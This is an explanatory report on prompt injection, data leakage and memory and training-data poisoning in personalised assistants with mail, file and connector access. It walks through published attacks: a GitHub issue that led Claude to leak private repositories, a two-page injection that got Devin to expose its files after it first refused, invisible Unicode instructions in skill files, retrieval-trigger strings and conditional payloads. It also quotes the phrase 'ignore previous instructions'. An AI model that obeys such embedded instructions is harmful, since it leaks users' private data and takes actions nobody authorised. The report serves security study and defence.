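# Prompt injection, data leakage and poisoning in personalised AI assistants

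## What are prompt injection, data leakage and poisoning?

Prompt injection, data leakage and poisoning are security problems in software built on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. In a prompt injection, someone gets their own text into a model's input and so changes what the model does. Data leakage occurs when private information reaches people who have no right to it. Poisoning means planting false or malicious material that the system will use later, either in its stored memory or in the model's training data.

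These problems affect personalised assistants most. Such assistants are language-model systems that use one user's own data, such as email, files, calendar and stored memories, to answer and act for that user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, is a typical example. Microsoft says Copilot's sources include the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the public web, and anything the user attaches to a request. The non-public part of such data is the assistant's private context. The assistant reaches it through connectors, links that let it read from or write to another service, such as a mailbox or a file store.

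### One request, one text

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread email". The assistant's software starts with the system instructions, in which the operator (the company that runs the assistant) describes the assistant's job and lists the tools it can use. The software then adds the user's request. Next, it may search saved notes from earlier sessions and add the closest matches, such as one saying that the user likes short summaries. This is called retrieval, and it can draw on stored documents as well as memories. The whole text the model works from, including anything retrieved, is its context.

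The model runs on this text and produces a tool call, a short structured string that names a function and its settings, here something like "read mailbox, unread only". The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the surrounding software recognises the string, fetches the messages through the mail connector, appends their text to the existing text, and runs the model again on the result. The new output may be the summary, or it may be another tool call to open an attachment, look up a contact or send a reply, in which case the process repeats.

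Products order these steps differently. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the user's data, a step the company calls grounding, and then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. The result is much the same. By the time the model writes its summary, its context contains text from the operator, the user, the model's own earlier output, and everyone whose unread message the software fetched.

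Copilot reads only what the signed-in user has permission to read, which keeps one employee's assistant out of another employee's files. But anyone who has the user's email address can still put text in the user's own inbox. Such text is untrusted content, meaning any text or image reaching the assistant that someone other than the user or the operator could have written. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that agent software typically feeds tool results back into the context without marking how far to trust them. In principle, the developer's instructions outrank the operator's, the operator's outrank the user's, and outside material ranks last. But according to Chu, most implementations in effect treat outside material as highly trusted.

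### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites query databases in a language called SQL, and careless programmers build each query by joining a fixed command to the text a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data part of the query early and add a new command, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

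In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples of the same gluing in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. His prompt told the model to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", as Willison (2022) recounts in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had already written of "a prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection".

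Willison hoped for a parameterised prompt, an interface that would take instructions in one field and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, and that injections through the data field still worked on it. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought a parameterised prompt would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the model architectures of the time.

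Developers of newer models wrap each part of the context in role tags, which label it as system instructions, user request, tool result or the model's own reasoning. They train the model to use text under the tool label as information without obeying it, but the tags are also just tokens in the context. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect the role a model assigns to text. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role it assigns to each token. The training data consisted of identical passages of neutral web text wrapped in each of the different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning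 scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. The score was again 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the wrong label made no difference.

Across 1,000 attempts by Ye and colleagues to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion of roles to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but the researchers also tested the effect of style directly. When they reworded injected text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Models appear to rely more on style, which an outsider can control, than on the provider's tags.

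David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks misleads security staff into expecting a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values separately. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should assume a successful attacker can do whatever the assistant's tools can do.

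Better training might teach models to respect the tags, up to a point, but *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies a difficulty that even perfect tags would not remove. A document might contain a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A programmer who writes a database query knows in advance which part is the command. People who use assistants often want them to act on other people's text ("deal with the invoice in this message"), so whether a piece of text is instruction or data depends on the request.

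### Direct and indirect injection

The 2022 examples were direct prompt injection, in which attackers type text into a system themselves to override the operator's instructions. When a recruitment startup released a GPT-3 bot that answered Twitter posts about remote work, strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The harm was mostly limited to the startup's embarrassment, because the bot didn't have access to anyone's mailbox.

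In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker and the user are the same person. They introduced indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the assistant reads change what it does. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. They leave the payload, the text containing their instructions, where the assistant is likely to read it while handling an innocent user's request. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in theirs telling the model to approve it for interview.

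Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with web search, an email account, an address book and a simple memory, before such products had reached the market. In one demonstration, malicious instructions in an incoming email made the assistant forward them to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read and forward them too. The researchers also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, through text on a web page that was invisible to the visitor. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a page, and in most cases the injected instructions continued to influence the model for the rest of the conversation. The researchers showed that such attacks can work but did not measure how often, and the mock assistant saw only content they had prepared. Their attack on a code-completion tool was much less robust and lost most of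 its effect inside larger programs.

### Leakage and poisoning

Unlike prompt injection, data leakage is an outcome and doesn't require an attacker. For example, an assistant can include a confidential detail in a reply to the wrong person. Exfiltration is leakage caused by an attacker, who gets private data the assistant can access moved to a place the attacker can read. An indirect injection is one way to do this, if the assistant has access to data worth taking and a way to send it out.

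Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store false facts or rules that affect later sessions. In an early demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an injection led a mock assistant to save part of the payload in its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation. That returned the saved text to the context, and it again made the assistant talk like a pirate, a harmless effect in this case. SQL injection has a similar delayed form, in which a website safely stores a malicious entry that another, less careful part of the program later runs as a command. Chang and colleagues point out that in an assistant, a rule from a stranger's document may also re-enter the context as trusted guidance, because it now comes from the assistant's own memory.

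Training-data poisoning happens earlier still. The attacker plants examples in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase, so the model can appear normal until then.

These attacks are easier to tell apart by timing than by technique, because the same sentence in an email could be used for an injection today or a false memory next month. Timing here means when the material reaches the assistant or the model, since an email can sit unread for a week before any harm begins.

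| Attack | Where the attacker's material goes | When it gets in | What it mainly harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own message to the assistant | This session | Secrecy of the operator's instructions; control of what the assistant does |
| Indirect prompt injection | An email, document or web page that the assistant reads for someone else | This session | Secrecy, correctness of answers, control of actions |
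| Memory poisoning | The assistant's stored memories | An earlier session | Correctness; control of actions when the stored item is a rule |
| Training-data poisoning | The data that shapes the model | Before deployment | Correctness and control, sometimes only after a trigger |

The timing also affects where a defender could find evidence. Chu, who sorts attacks by the gap between planting and harm, observes that a poisoned memory enters as an ordinary write and takes effect as an ordinary read, and that no single session contains both. An audit that compares sessions could still catch it. A backdoor leaves nothing in the memory store because it sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Official classifications draw similar distinctions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life when they occur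 and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, lists the hijacking of an agent's goals and the poisoning of its memory as separate agent risks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

The harms overlap more than the timings of the attacks do. Secrecy fails when a stranger learns what was in the mailbox. Correctness fails when the summary misreports a message or leaves out a sender without saying so. Control fails when the assistant sends, deletes or forwards something the user never asked it to. One payload can cause all three failures, and the forwarding email in the 2023 demonstration already made the assistant use private data (the address book) and take an action nobody had requested.

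### The usual attacker

The standard attacker in this field is an outsider who can email the user, share a document or publish a web page, but cannot see the model's weights, the operator's instructions or any of the user's data. In Chu's terms, the attacker's position is external and their knowledge is "black-box", meaning that they can see at most the system's inputs and outputs. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant may not see even those, but they can open an account on the same product and practise there.

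Such an attacker can do damage because the assistant makes up for most of what they lack. The assistant can access the mailbox for them, and they don't need to know what is in it, because an instruction can describe the wanted item in general terms and leave the search to the model. Greshake and colleagues found that stating a goal was often enough. When Bing Chat was told only to persuade a user without raising suspicion, it chose its own topics and methods of persuasion. The researchers also noted that the attack takes less technical skill and less money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, which generally required some control over the model or knowledge of it.

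Some attackers start with more access or trust than others. Chu includes supply-chain attackers, who can tamper with a model or tool before the operator installs it. Most training-data poisoning needs roughly this kind of access. Chang and colleagues add insiders. If a company's assistant treats all internal mail as trusted, a colleague can send the same sentence an outsider would, and it will be labelled as trusted.

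## Why does more personal context make an assistant easier to attack?

An outsider who wants to steal private data through someone's assistant needs a place to write text that the assistant will read, private data the assistant can access, and a way to get that data out. Together these make up the assistant's attack surface, and personalisation usually enlarges all three at once.

A chatbot without connectors reads only what its user types or pastes, so an attacker has to get the user to paste in malicious instructions. With a mail connector, anyone who has the user's address can send text that the assistant may read. A calendar lets in text from anyone who can send an invitation, shared files from anyone who can edit or comment on them, and web access from anyone who can publish a page. Mail, calendars and files also give the assistant access to private data, such as correspondence, meetings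 and contracts. Stored memories add more private data, and an attacker who gets something false saved there can also use it to influence the assistant.

Some of the ways data can leave an assistant are easy to overlook. Sending email is an obvious one, but Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, can send data out in the address it requests. A link in the assistant's answer can do the same if the user clicks it.

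One connector can supply all three parts. Willison's example is the official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could propose code changes that exposed the private code to outsiders. A plain chat product can also combine all three. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison notes that the past conversations remembered by Anthropic's assistant Claude are private data, and that its web-fetching tool can both bring in hostile text and send data out. Anthropic therefore restricts which addresses the tool may visit.

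### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system. He argues that an attacker can easily get such a system to fetch private data and send it to them.

Theft by injection requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them blocks it, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. An assistant that reads no untrusted content never receives an outsider's instructions, and one without private data has nothing worth stealing. If the assistant has no way to send data out, it may still follow the instructions and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

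Deciding which part to remove is harder. A personalised assistant needs private data, and it can't avoid untrusted content without ignoring incoming mail. Willison thinks exits are generally the easiest to remove, and vendors closed them to fix most of the attacks he has collected. But some exits are hard to recognise. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) used an injection to make a test agent encode a Social Security number in a feature of its output that they could decode. Any text the assistant writes that reaches outsiders is therefore a possible exit.

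Blocking theft also does not prevent other harms. Suppose an assistant can read and delete mail but cannot send anything out. An attacker could still make it tell the user that a supplier has changed its bank account, and delete the message that contradicts this. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer with full system privileges. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, an injection could cause it to install software and rewrite its memory files, among other things. *ASTELD* defines the third part of the trifecta broadly, as the ability to communicate with outside services and act on them. Willison's definition covers only communication that could carry stolen data, so an agent without that ability could still install software and rewrite its memory files.

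An attacker who only wants a false answer needs neither private data nor a way to send data out. In *LongPIBench*, a set of tests on long documents, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) put text posing as a message from the employer's hiring staff into synthetic CVs. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marked 98% of the candidates as qualified, compared with 5% without the text.

### Counting the routes

Suppose an assistant reads mail, calendar entries, shared files and web pages, and can send data out through an email, an image load or a web request. An injected instruction can arrive through any of the four sources and send data out through any of the three exits, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 routes. If the user then adds a chat connector that lets outside guests post and the assistant reply, it adds one source and one exit, raising the total to 5 × 4 = 20 routes.

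Of the eight new routes, three run from chat to an existing exit, four run from an existing way in to chat, and one uses chat at both ends. Someone who reviewed the chat connector by itself would find only that last route and miss the other seven. In general, *m* ways in and *n* exits give *m* × *n* routes, and adding a connector that is both creates *m* + *n* + 1 more. If *m* or *n* is zero, there are no routes, as in the trifecta argument. Each private store increases what an attacker can take through any route, but doesn't add routes.

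Twenty routes need not be much more dangerous than twelve, because the same model handles all of them and may resist a given injected text wherever it appears. But more routes help an attacker who can pick the best one. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared the same injected text in a random place and in a place that a ranking predicted would be vulnerable. Against GPT-4o, using the predicted place raised the success rate from 38.8% to 77.1% in one test and from 25.6% to 34.7% in another. Agents using GPT-5.6 and Claude models were nearly immune to the same text. That immunity may not extend to other injected text, since Liu and colleagues found that text posing as an authority succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of attempts on long documents, averaged over four tasks.

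Harmless parts can also become dangerous in combination on public registries. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. On their own, 651 of these had no dangerous combination of abilities, such as reading files and contacting the network. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scan found a dangerous combination in 22.25% of them. After a human audit of 200 flags, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flags, or roughly 14,000, were real risks. Checking skills one at a time would miss all of them.

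Another result from the same study gives reason for caution about such counts. When Wang and colleagues kept a harmful request fixed and changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest (17 of 18 trials) with no skills installed. The requests were explicit, not injections hidden in content, but the result still suggests that the model determines whether an attack succeeds and the installed tools determine what it can then reach.

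### An outsider with an employee's access

A personalised assistant is a confused deputy because it acts with its user's permissions but can follow instructions from anyone who can write to it. Suppose an outsider sends an employee an email with hidden text asking for the latest draft contract. The company's file store would refuse the outsider, who has no account. But the assistant reads the email, follows the hidden text and requests the contract with the employee's permissions. The file store confirms that the employee may read the contract and returns it. The access checks all work as designed, but they don't cover whose request the assistant is following.

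The permissions an assistant inherits from its user also determine how much an attack can expose. Underhill (2026) reports in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the security company Varonis found a flaw in Copilot. Varonis's director of research said an attack could reach "everything the user can access", which included emails, documents, meeting data and login codes.

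Few tasks need as much access as a personalised assistant has. To summarise one email, an assistant needs only that email, and a system built on least privilege would give it nothing else for that task. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, found no such limit in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connectors. MCP also does nothing to stop retrieved text from influencing later tool calls. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools, and found 1,062 that an attacker could use for some stage of a data theft. Their attack works even if every server is honest and secure, because it chains legitimate tools, such as one that reads public posts, one that opens local files and one that sends mail.

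*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager whose assistant connects to email, customer support, two project trackers and a data warehouse. A customer can write a support message but can't access the warehouse. Because the assistant can access both, the customer can use a support message to ask it for warehouse data.

The provider of a connector could also be the attacker. In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a weather connector cannot query a banking connector, but it can return instructions for the assistant to do so. Installing a connector therefore gives its provider a possible route to the data behind all the others. The Claude Desktop app asks the user to approve each tool call, which might expose the attack. However, MCP's documentation only recommends this approval step, so another app could run the calls without asking.

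### Scattered secrets and familiar details

An attacker can have the assistant search several stores and combine the results. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes attacks that combine small, harmless pieces of data into something sensitive. For example, a planned takeover might appear in emails under a code name, in the calendar as meetings with a bank, and in a file that explains the code names. None of these reveals much by itself. Each lookup would seem like ordinary work, so a defender would have to notice the pattern across lookups. Chu describes the same difficulty in agents generally, where a series of individually authorised actions can cause harm.

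Personal details can also make a payload more convincing. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker read-only access to an earlier, harmless conversation between a user and an agent. The attacker then had to place one message in content the agent would read later. If the conversation mentioned a failed payment, for example, the message could present a fraudulent transfer as the step needed to complete the payment.

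In one comparison, the standard attack succeeded in 24.6% of attempts. Messages that included a detail from the conversation succeeded in 29.5%, those with more persuasive wording in 38.0%, and those with both in 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the wording. The figures have no margins of error, so the 6.6 points that the detail added to persuasive wording may be imprecise. An outside attacker usually can't read the user's conversations, although a malicious connector might, and a supplier or former colleague would know some similar details anyway.

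### Can context help a defence?

More personal context could arguably make an assistant harder to attack, because the assistant can compare a request with the user's contacts, habits and current task. If the user asked for a summary of their mail, an instruction to send the payroll file to an address they have never written to should look odd. An assistant with no history would have less to compare the instruction with.

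Knowledge of the task seems to help defend against injection. When Han and colleagues repeated the user's instruction to the agent, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 44.6% to 21.6%. A detector for injected text lowered it more, to 6.2%. Han and colleagues point out that a message can cite a true fact from the user's history and still ask for something the user hasn't authorised. A defence that checks only whether the details are right would let such a message through.

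Experiments on the amount of context give mixed results. Liu and colleagues asked a model to review a research paper containing an injection. They gave it the abstract, then the abstract and two more sections, then the whole paper, and changed nothing else. Without a defence, the model was vulnerable at every length. With MetaSecAlign 8B, a small model trained to ignore injected instructions, attack success rose from 0% on the abstract to 78% on the full paper. With PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the injected passage, it rose from 13% to 45%. The added text weakened both defences even though it was harmless. The researchers don't know why, but the injection may be harder to pick out in a longer text, or its position relative to the user's instruction may matter. They tested single documents, not agents that use tools.

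*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent and found that injections worked less well later in a task. An injection in the result of the first tool call succeeded in 60% of trials, falling to 20% at the second call, 10% at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth. This may be because an agent well into its task is harder to divert. But each figure comes from only 20 trials on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

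None of these experiments tested whether knowing a user personally helps a model notice odd requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) comes closer, and shows that familiarity with a user can make a model more permissive. GPT-4o-mini complied with 23.1% of harmful requests without a memory of the user, and with an average of 28.8% across three memory systems. For one profile with added personal details such as names and addresses, the rates were 34.2% without memory and 46.5% with it. The requests came from the user, so the study does not measure resistance to a stranger's instructions.

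Context may be more useful for limiting what the assistant can do than for helping the model judge requests. In a small pilot for *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), software used the task to select which tools the agent could call, about 2.4 on average. Injections succeeded in none of 108 runs, compared with 14.8% and 9.3% in two other set-ups. The paper attributes this largely to the agent usually lacking the tools the attacker needed. The pilot covered only six tasks, and the selection step could itself be attacked. When a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to choose it for every task, a language model doing the selecting made it available in all 39 tasks tested, though two milder descriptions never worked.

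## How does an indirect prompt injection take control of an assistant?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice that arrived by email, and someone has added a line to the invoice telling the assistant to send a copy to an outside address. The attack succeeds only if the assistant's software loads the invoice into the model's context, the model treats the added line as an instruction and produces a tool call to carry it out, and the software runs that call. An attack that needs several calls also fails if the model stops following the instruction partway through.

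He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe an injection in terms of two tasks. The user task, $T_u$, is what the user asked for (the summary). The malicious task, $T_m$, is what the attacker wants done (sending the copy). At each step $t$ the model picks an action $A_t$ on the basis of the context $H_t$, which holds the user task and all earlier actions and tool results:

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

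Here $O$ stands for the tool results and $\pi$ for the model's policy, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next actions. The attacker can change only some of the tool results, not the policy or the user's request. The same model then chooses its actions based on the altered context, and the attack succeeds if those actions complete $T_m$. The assistant may still complete the user task, so the user could receive an accurate summary of the invoice and have no reason to suspect anything.

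### A search has to return the payload

Anyone can email a payload to the user, but the assistant may never load it. If the user asks for a summary of today's unread mail, the assistant loads all of those messages, including the attacker's. If the user asks how the company closes a deal, the assistant searches the mailbox and loads only the few best matches. An email that contains only hostile instructions is a poor match for that question.

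In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests mostly skipped the retrieval stage, for instance by putting the payload in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. They planted a hostile text in 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each and ran ordinary questions against them. Without special preparation, the text never appeared among the top five results.

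The searches in this study used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search compares the question's vector with each document's and returns the closest. To exploit this, the researchers split the hostile text into an attack fragment $D$, which contains the instructions, and a trigger fragment $x$, a short string in front of it that serves only to improve the match. For a user's question $q$ and an embedding model $E$, they looked for a string that makes this score high:

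$$f(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big)$$

The function sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and $x \,\|\, D$ means $x$ followed by $D$. An automated procedure samples candidate strings, keeps the ones that score best and samples new ones similar to them. It needs only ordinary access to the embedding model and cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model.

On seven of the collections, a trigger of five to ten tokens put the text in the top five results almost every time. On two harder ones, it typically took about 15 tokens to do so more than 80% of the time. Success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, so an attacker does best with questions that the emails in the mailbox match poorly. The size of a collection made no visible difference.

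The attacker also has to guess what the user will ask and which embedding model the product uses. The guess about the question can be rough, since rewording the questions lowered success by less than 10 points on most collections. Guessing the right model matters more, because triggers built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested only embedding search, and they acknowledge that products that also match keywords, or re-sort the results with another model, might resist the attack better.

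They then tested complete attacks on email agents, using a real user's mail from the Enron archive and ten questions that user might plausibly ask. In the most effective version, the search returned the malicious email in at least 98% of attempts. The email has to reach the agent's context for the attack to work, but whether the attack then succeeded depended heavily on its goal. A single agent running on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of attempts, but gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 16% and ran the attacker's script in only 2%.

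When the researchers divided the work among several GPT-4o agents, the script ran in 80% of attempts. They suggest that the code-running agent accepted a script from another agent because it saw neither the email nor the user's request. But they also adapted the payload to the new set-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

### From text to tool call

For the attack to work, the model has to act on the payload once it is in the context. Payloads often contain a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but they don't need one. In an example from He and colleagues, the payload presents sending all of a company's chat messages to an outside site as a routine audit step after a new colleague joins. The payload got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions.

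Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a complete attack through the GitHub connector that Willison used as his example. The security company set up a GitHub account with a public repository (a project folder) for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. It then filed an issue (a public bug report) in the public repository and put a payload in it. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. This request covered every open issue, so the payload didn't have to rank highly in a search to be read. Claude read it, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed code change on the public one, where anyone could see it. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

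Invariant Labs, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, ran the demonstration on its own test account. But the attack required no unusual access. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it exploited no bug in the connector, which works on the user's account. The user could have refused the tool calls in Claude Desktop, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

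### How the payload stays in the context

The GitHub leak took several tool calls, and the payload was in the context for each of them. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, express this as an accumulation rule:

$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus \tau_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the context after step $k$, $\tau_k$ is the record of that step (the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result), and $\oplus$ means appending. Because the rule never removes anything, a payload that arrives in the result of step $j$ stays in every context from $c_j$ onward, and the model processes it again at every later decision. After Claude opened a private repository, its context held both the payload and a record of Claude acting on it, which may have made the next malicious step look like a normal continuation.

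Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for testing agents, to measure how timing affects an injection's success. In tasks with four tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time if it arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. They attribute this to persistence, since an earlier injection has more chances to work.

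Repeated reading probably explains only part of the gap. If each reading gave the payload the same independent chance of success, a success rate of 15.4% from the second step would imply only about 20% from the first, which adds just one reading. An agent well into its task may also be harder to divert, which could explain the similar decline on GPT-4o-mini too. The zero success rate for the fourth call could be an artefact, because an attack that needs another tool call can't succeed in a run that has none left.

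### Nine ways in which injections differ

Two injections can go through the same stages and still require different defences. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two values. They include a dimension only if it changes which defences work or the assumptions those defences depend on. The table applies all nine to the invoice summary.

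| Dimension | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The invoice comes from an outside supplier, whom the system treats as untrusted | It comes from a colleague, whom the system treats as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One line contains the whole attack | The invoice contains part of it and a linked page the rest |
| Visibility | The line appears on the page | The line sits in metadata that the user's viewer doesn't show |
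| Interpretability | A reviewer can read the line directly | A reviewer would have to decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | Send the invoice to the attacker | Send it only if the user asks to pay it |
| Change to the assistant | Copy this invoice once | Save a rule to copy every future invoice |
| Topic | Replace the summary with an unrelated advertisement | Report a false total |
| Intended effect | Add an action, such as paying the invoice | Change only content, such as reporting $50 instead of $500 |
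| User's task | Leave the summary missing or wrong | Give a correct summary and also send the attacker a copy |

Every injection has one of two values on each of the nine dimensions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Existing benchmarks leave many of these combinations untested, and 13% of the possible pairs of values never appear together in them.

**Trusted and untrusted sources.** The source label records how the system's policy treats a source, and the policy can be wrong about a particular file. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He took a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in Unicode Tag characters, which are invisible on screen but readable by some models. A careful user who opened the file would have seen only the original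 text. When he used the altered skill, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a command that downloaded and executed a script.

Rehberger had switched on automatic approval for such commands. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code detected the invisible characters and refused, although he found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website. Checking for unusual characters helps only against instructions hidden this way. *When Skills Lie* (2026) reports that instructions in a hidden HTML comment at the end of a legitimate skill also influenced models, until the researchers added a system prompt that forbade sensitive actions. A defence that restricts only untrusted content would not cover either file if the system treats installed skills as trusted.

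An injection with a conditional trigger can stay inactive during a security check. For example, a payload might tell the assistant to send an invoice to the attacker only if the user asks to pay it. A request for a summary doesn't meet the condition, but a payment request later in the same session does. Some detectors run the agent on suspicious content with the user's task masked, or with a test question that has a known answer, and look for signs that the content has taken control. They can miss this payload because the test contains no payment request.

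The condition can be almost anything the attacker expects to happen. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, it was the user's reply when Copilot asked whether a summary had been helpful. Attackers can also use a condition to make an injection fit the conversation. For example, instructions about payment will look relevant if they take effect only when the user wants to pay.

An attacker can split an injection into several partial payloads. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* (August 2025), Rehberger used instructions on a web page to try to make Devin, a Cognition coding agent that can work without supervision, expose its own files to the internet. Devin refused at first, so he split the attack across two pages. On the first, he instructed Devin to start a web server for its files on its own machine, which can be an ordinary step in web development, and then visit the second page.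 There, he instructed it to open the server to the internet and leak the server's address. Devin complied without objection.

A detector that examines each page separately would have to recognise the attack from one half of it. The GitHub attack also took several steps, but a single issue contained all the instructions, so a detector could examine them together. Rehberger reported the Devin problem in April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report but had not answered his questions about a fix when he published.

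Some injections change the content of the assistant's work without adding any actions. For example, an attacker can make the assistant report $50 instead of $500 in a summary the user requested. A check on which tools the assistant used finds nothing wrong. The same applies if the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice and the payload changes the account number. He and colleagues call these data-flow attacks and distinguish them from control-flow attacks, which require tools the user's task doesn't need. They consider data-flow attacks generally harder to stop, because taking away unneeded tools has no effect on them. An organisation that selects an agent's tools to suit each task is therefore still exposed to these attacks.

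Chang, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo attacks to be conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at content. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, resisted all 40 originals, but seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it. The researchers had chosen Luna partly because it resisted the originals, and they changed three properties at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. It does show that a model can resist every tested injection of one kind and still be vulnerable to another.

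### When the same sentence is a legitimate instruction

A company's rules can determine whether an instruction is an attack. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) added a step to a skill file for making presentations that uploads every edited file to a backup server, and tested such instructions under two kinds of policy. One approves backups to that server, so the assistant should carry out the step. The other forbids transfers to unapproved destinations, so the same step is a data breach. Defences that separate instructions from data don't help much here, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions and the assistant is supposed to follow most of them.

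How an assistant should treat an instruction in a text also depends on what the user asked for. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, use the example of a product review that contains a sentence worded as an instruction. If the user wants the review translated, the assistant should translate that sentence along with the rest. If the user wants a summary, the assistant may be right to leave it out. If the user wants the text's instructions carried out, as in the earlier example of the completed report, the assistant should follow them.

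A filter that receives only the incoming text can't be right in every case, because it classifies a sentence the same way whatever the user asked for. If the sentence is an attack in one task and a legitimate instruction in another, the filter will misclassify it in one of them.

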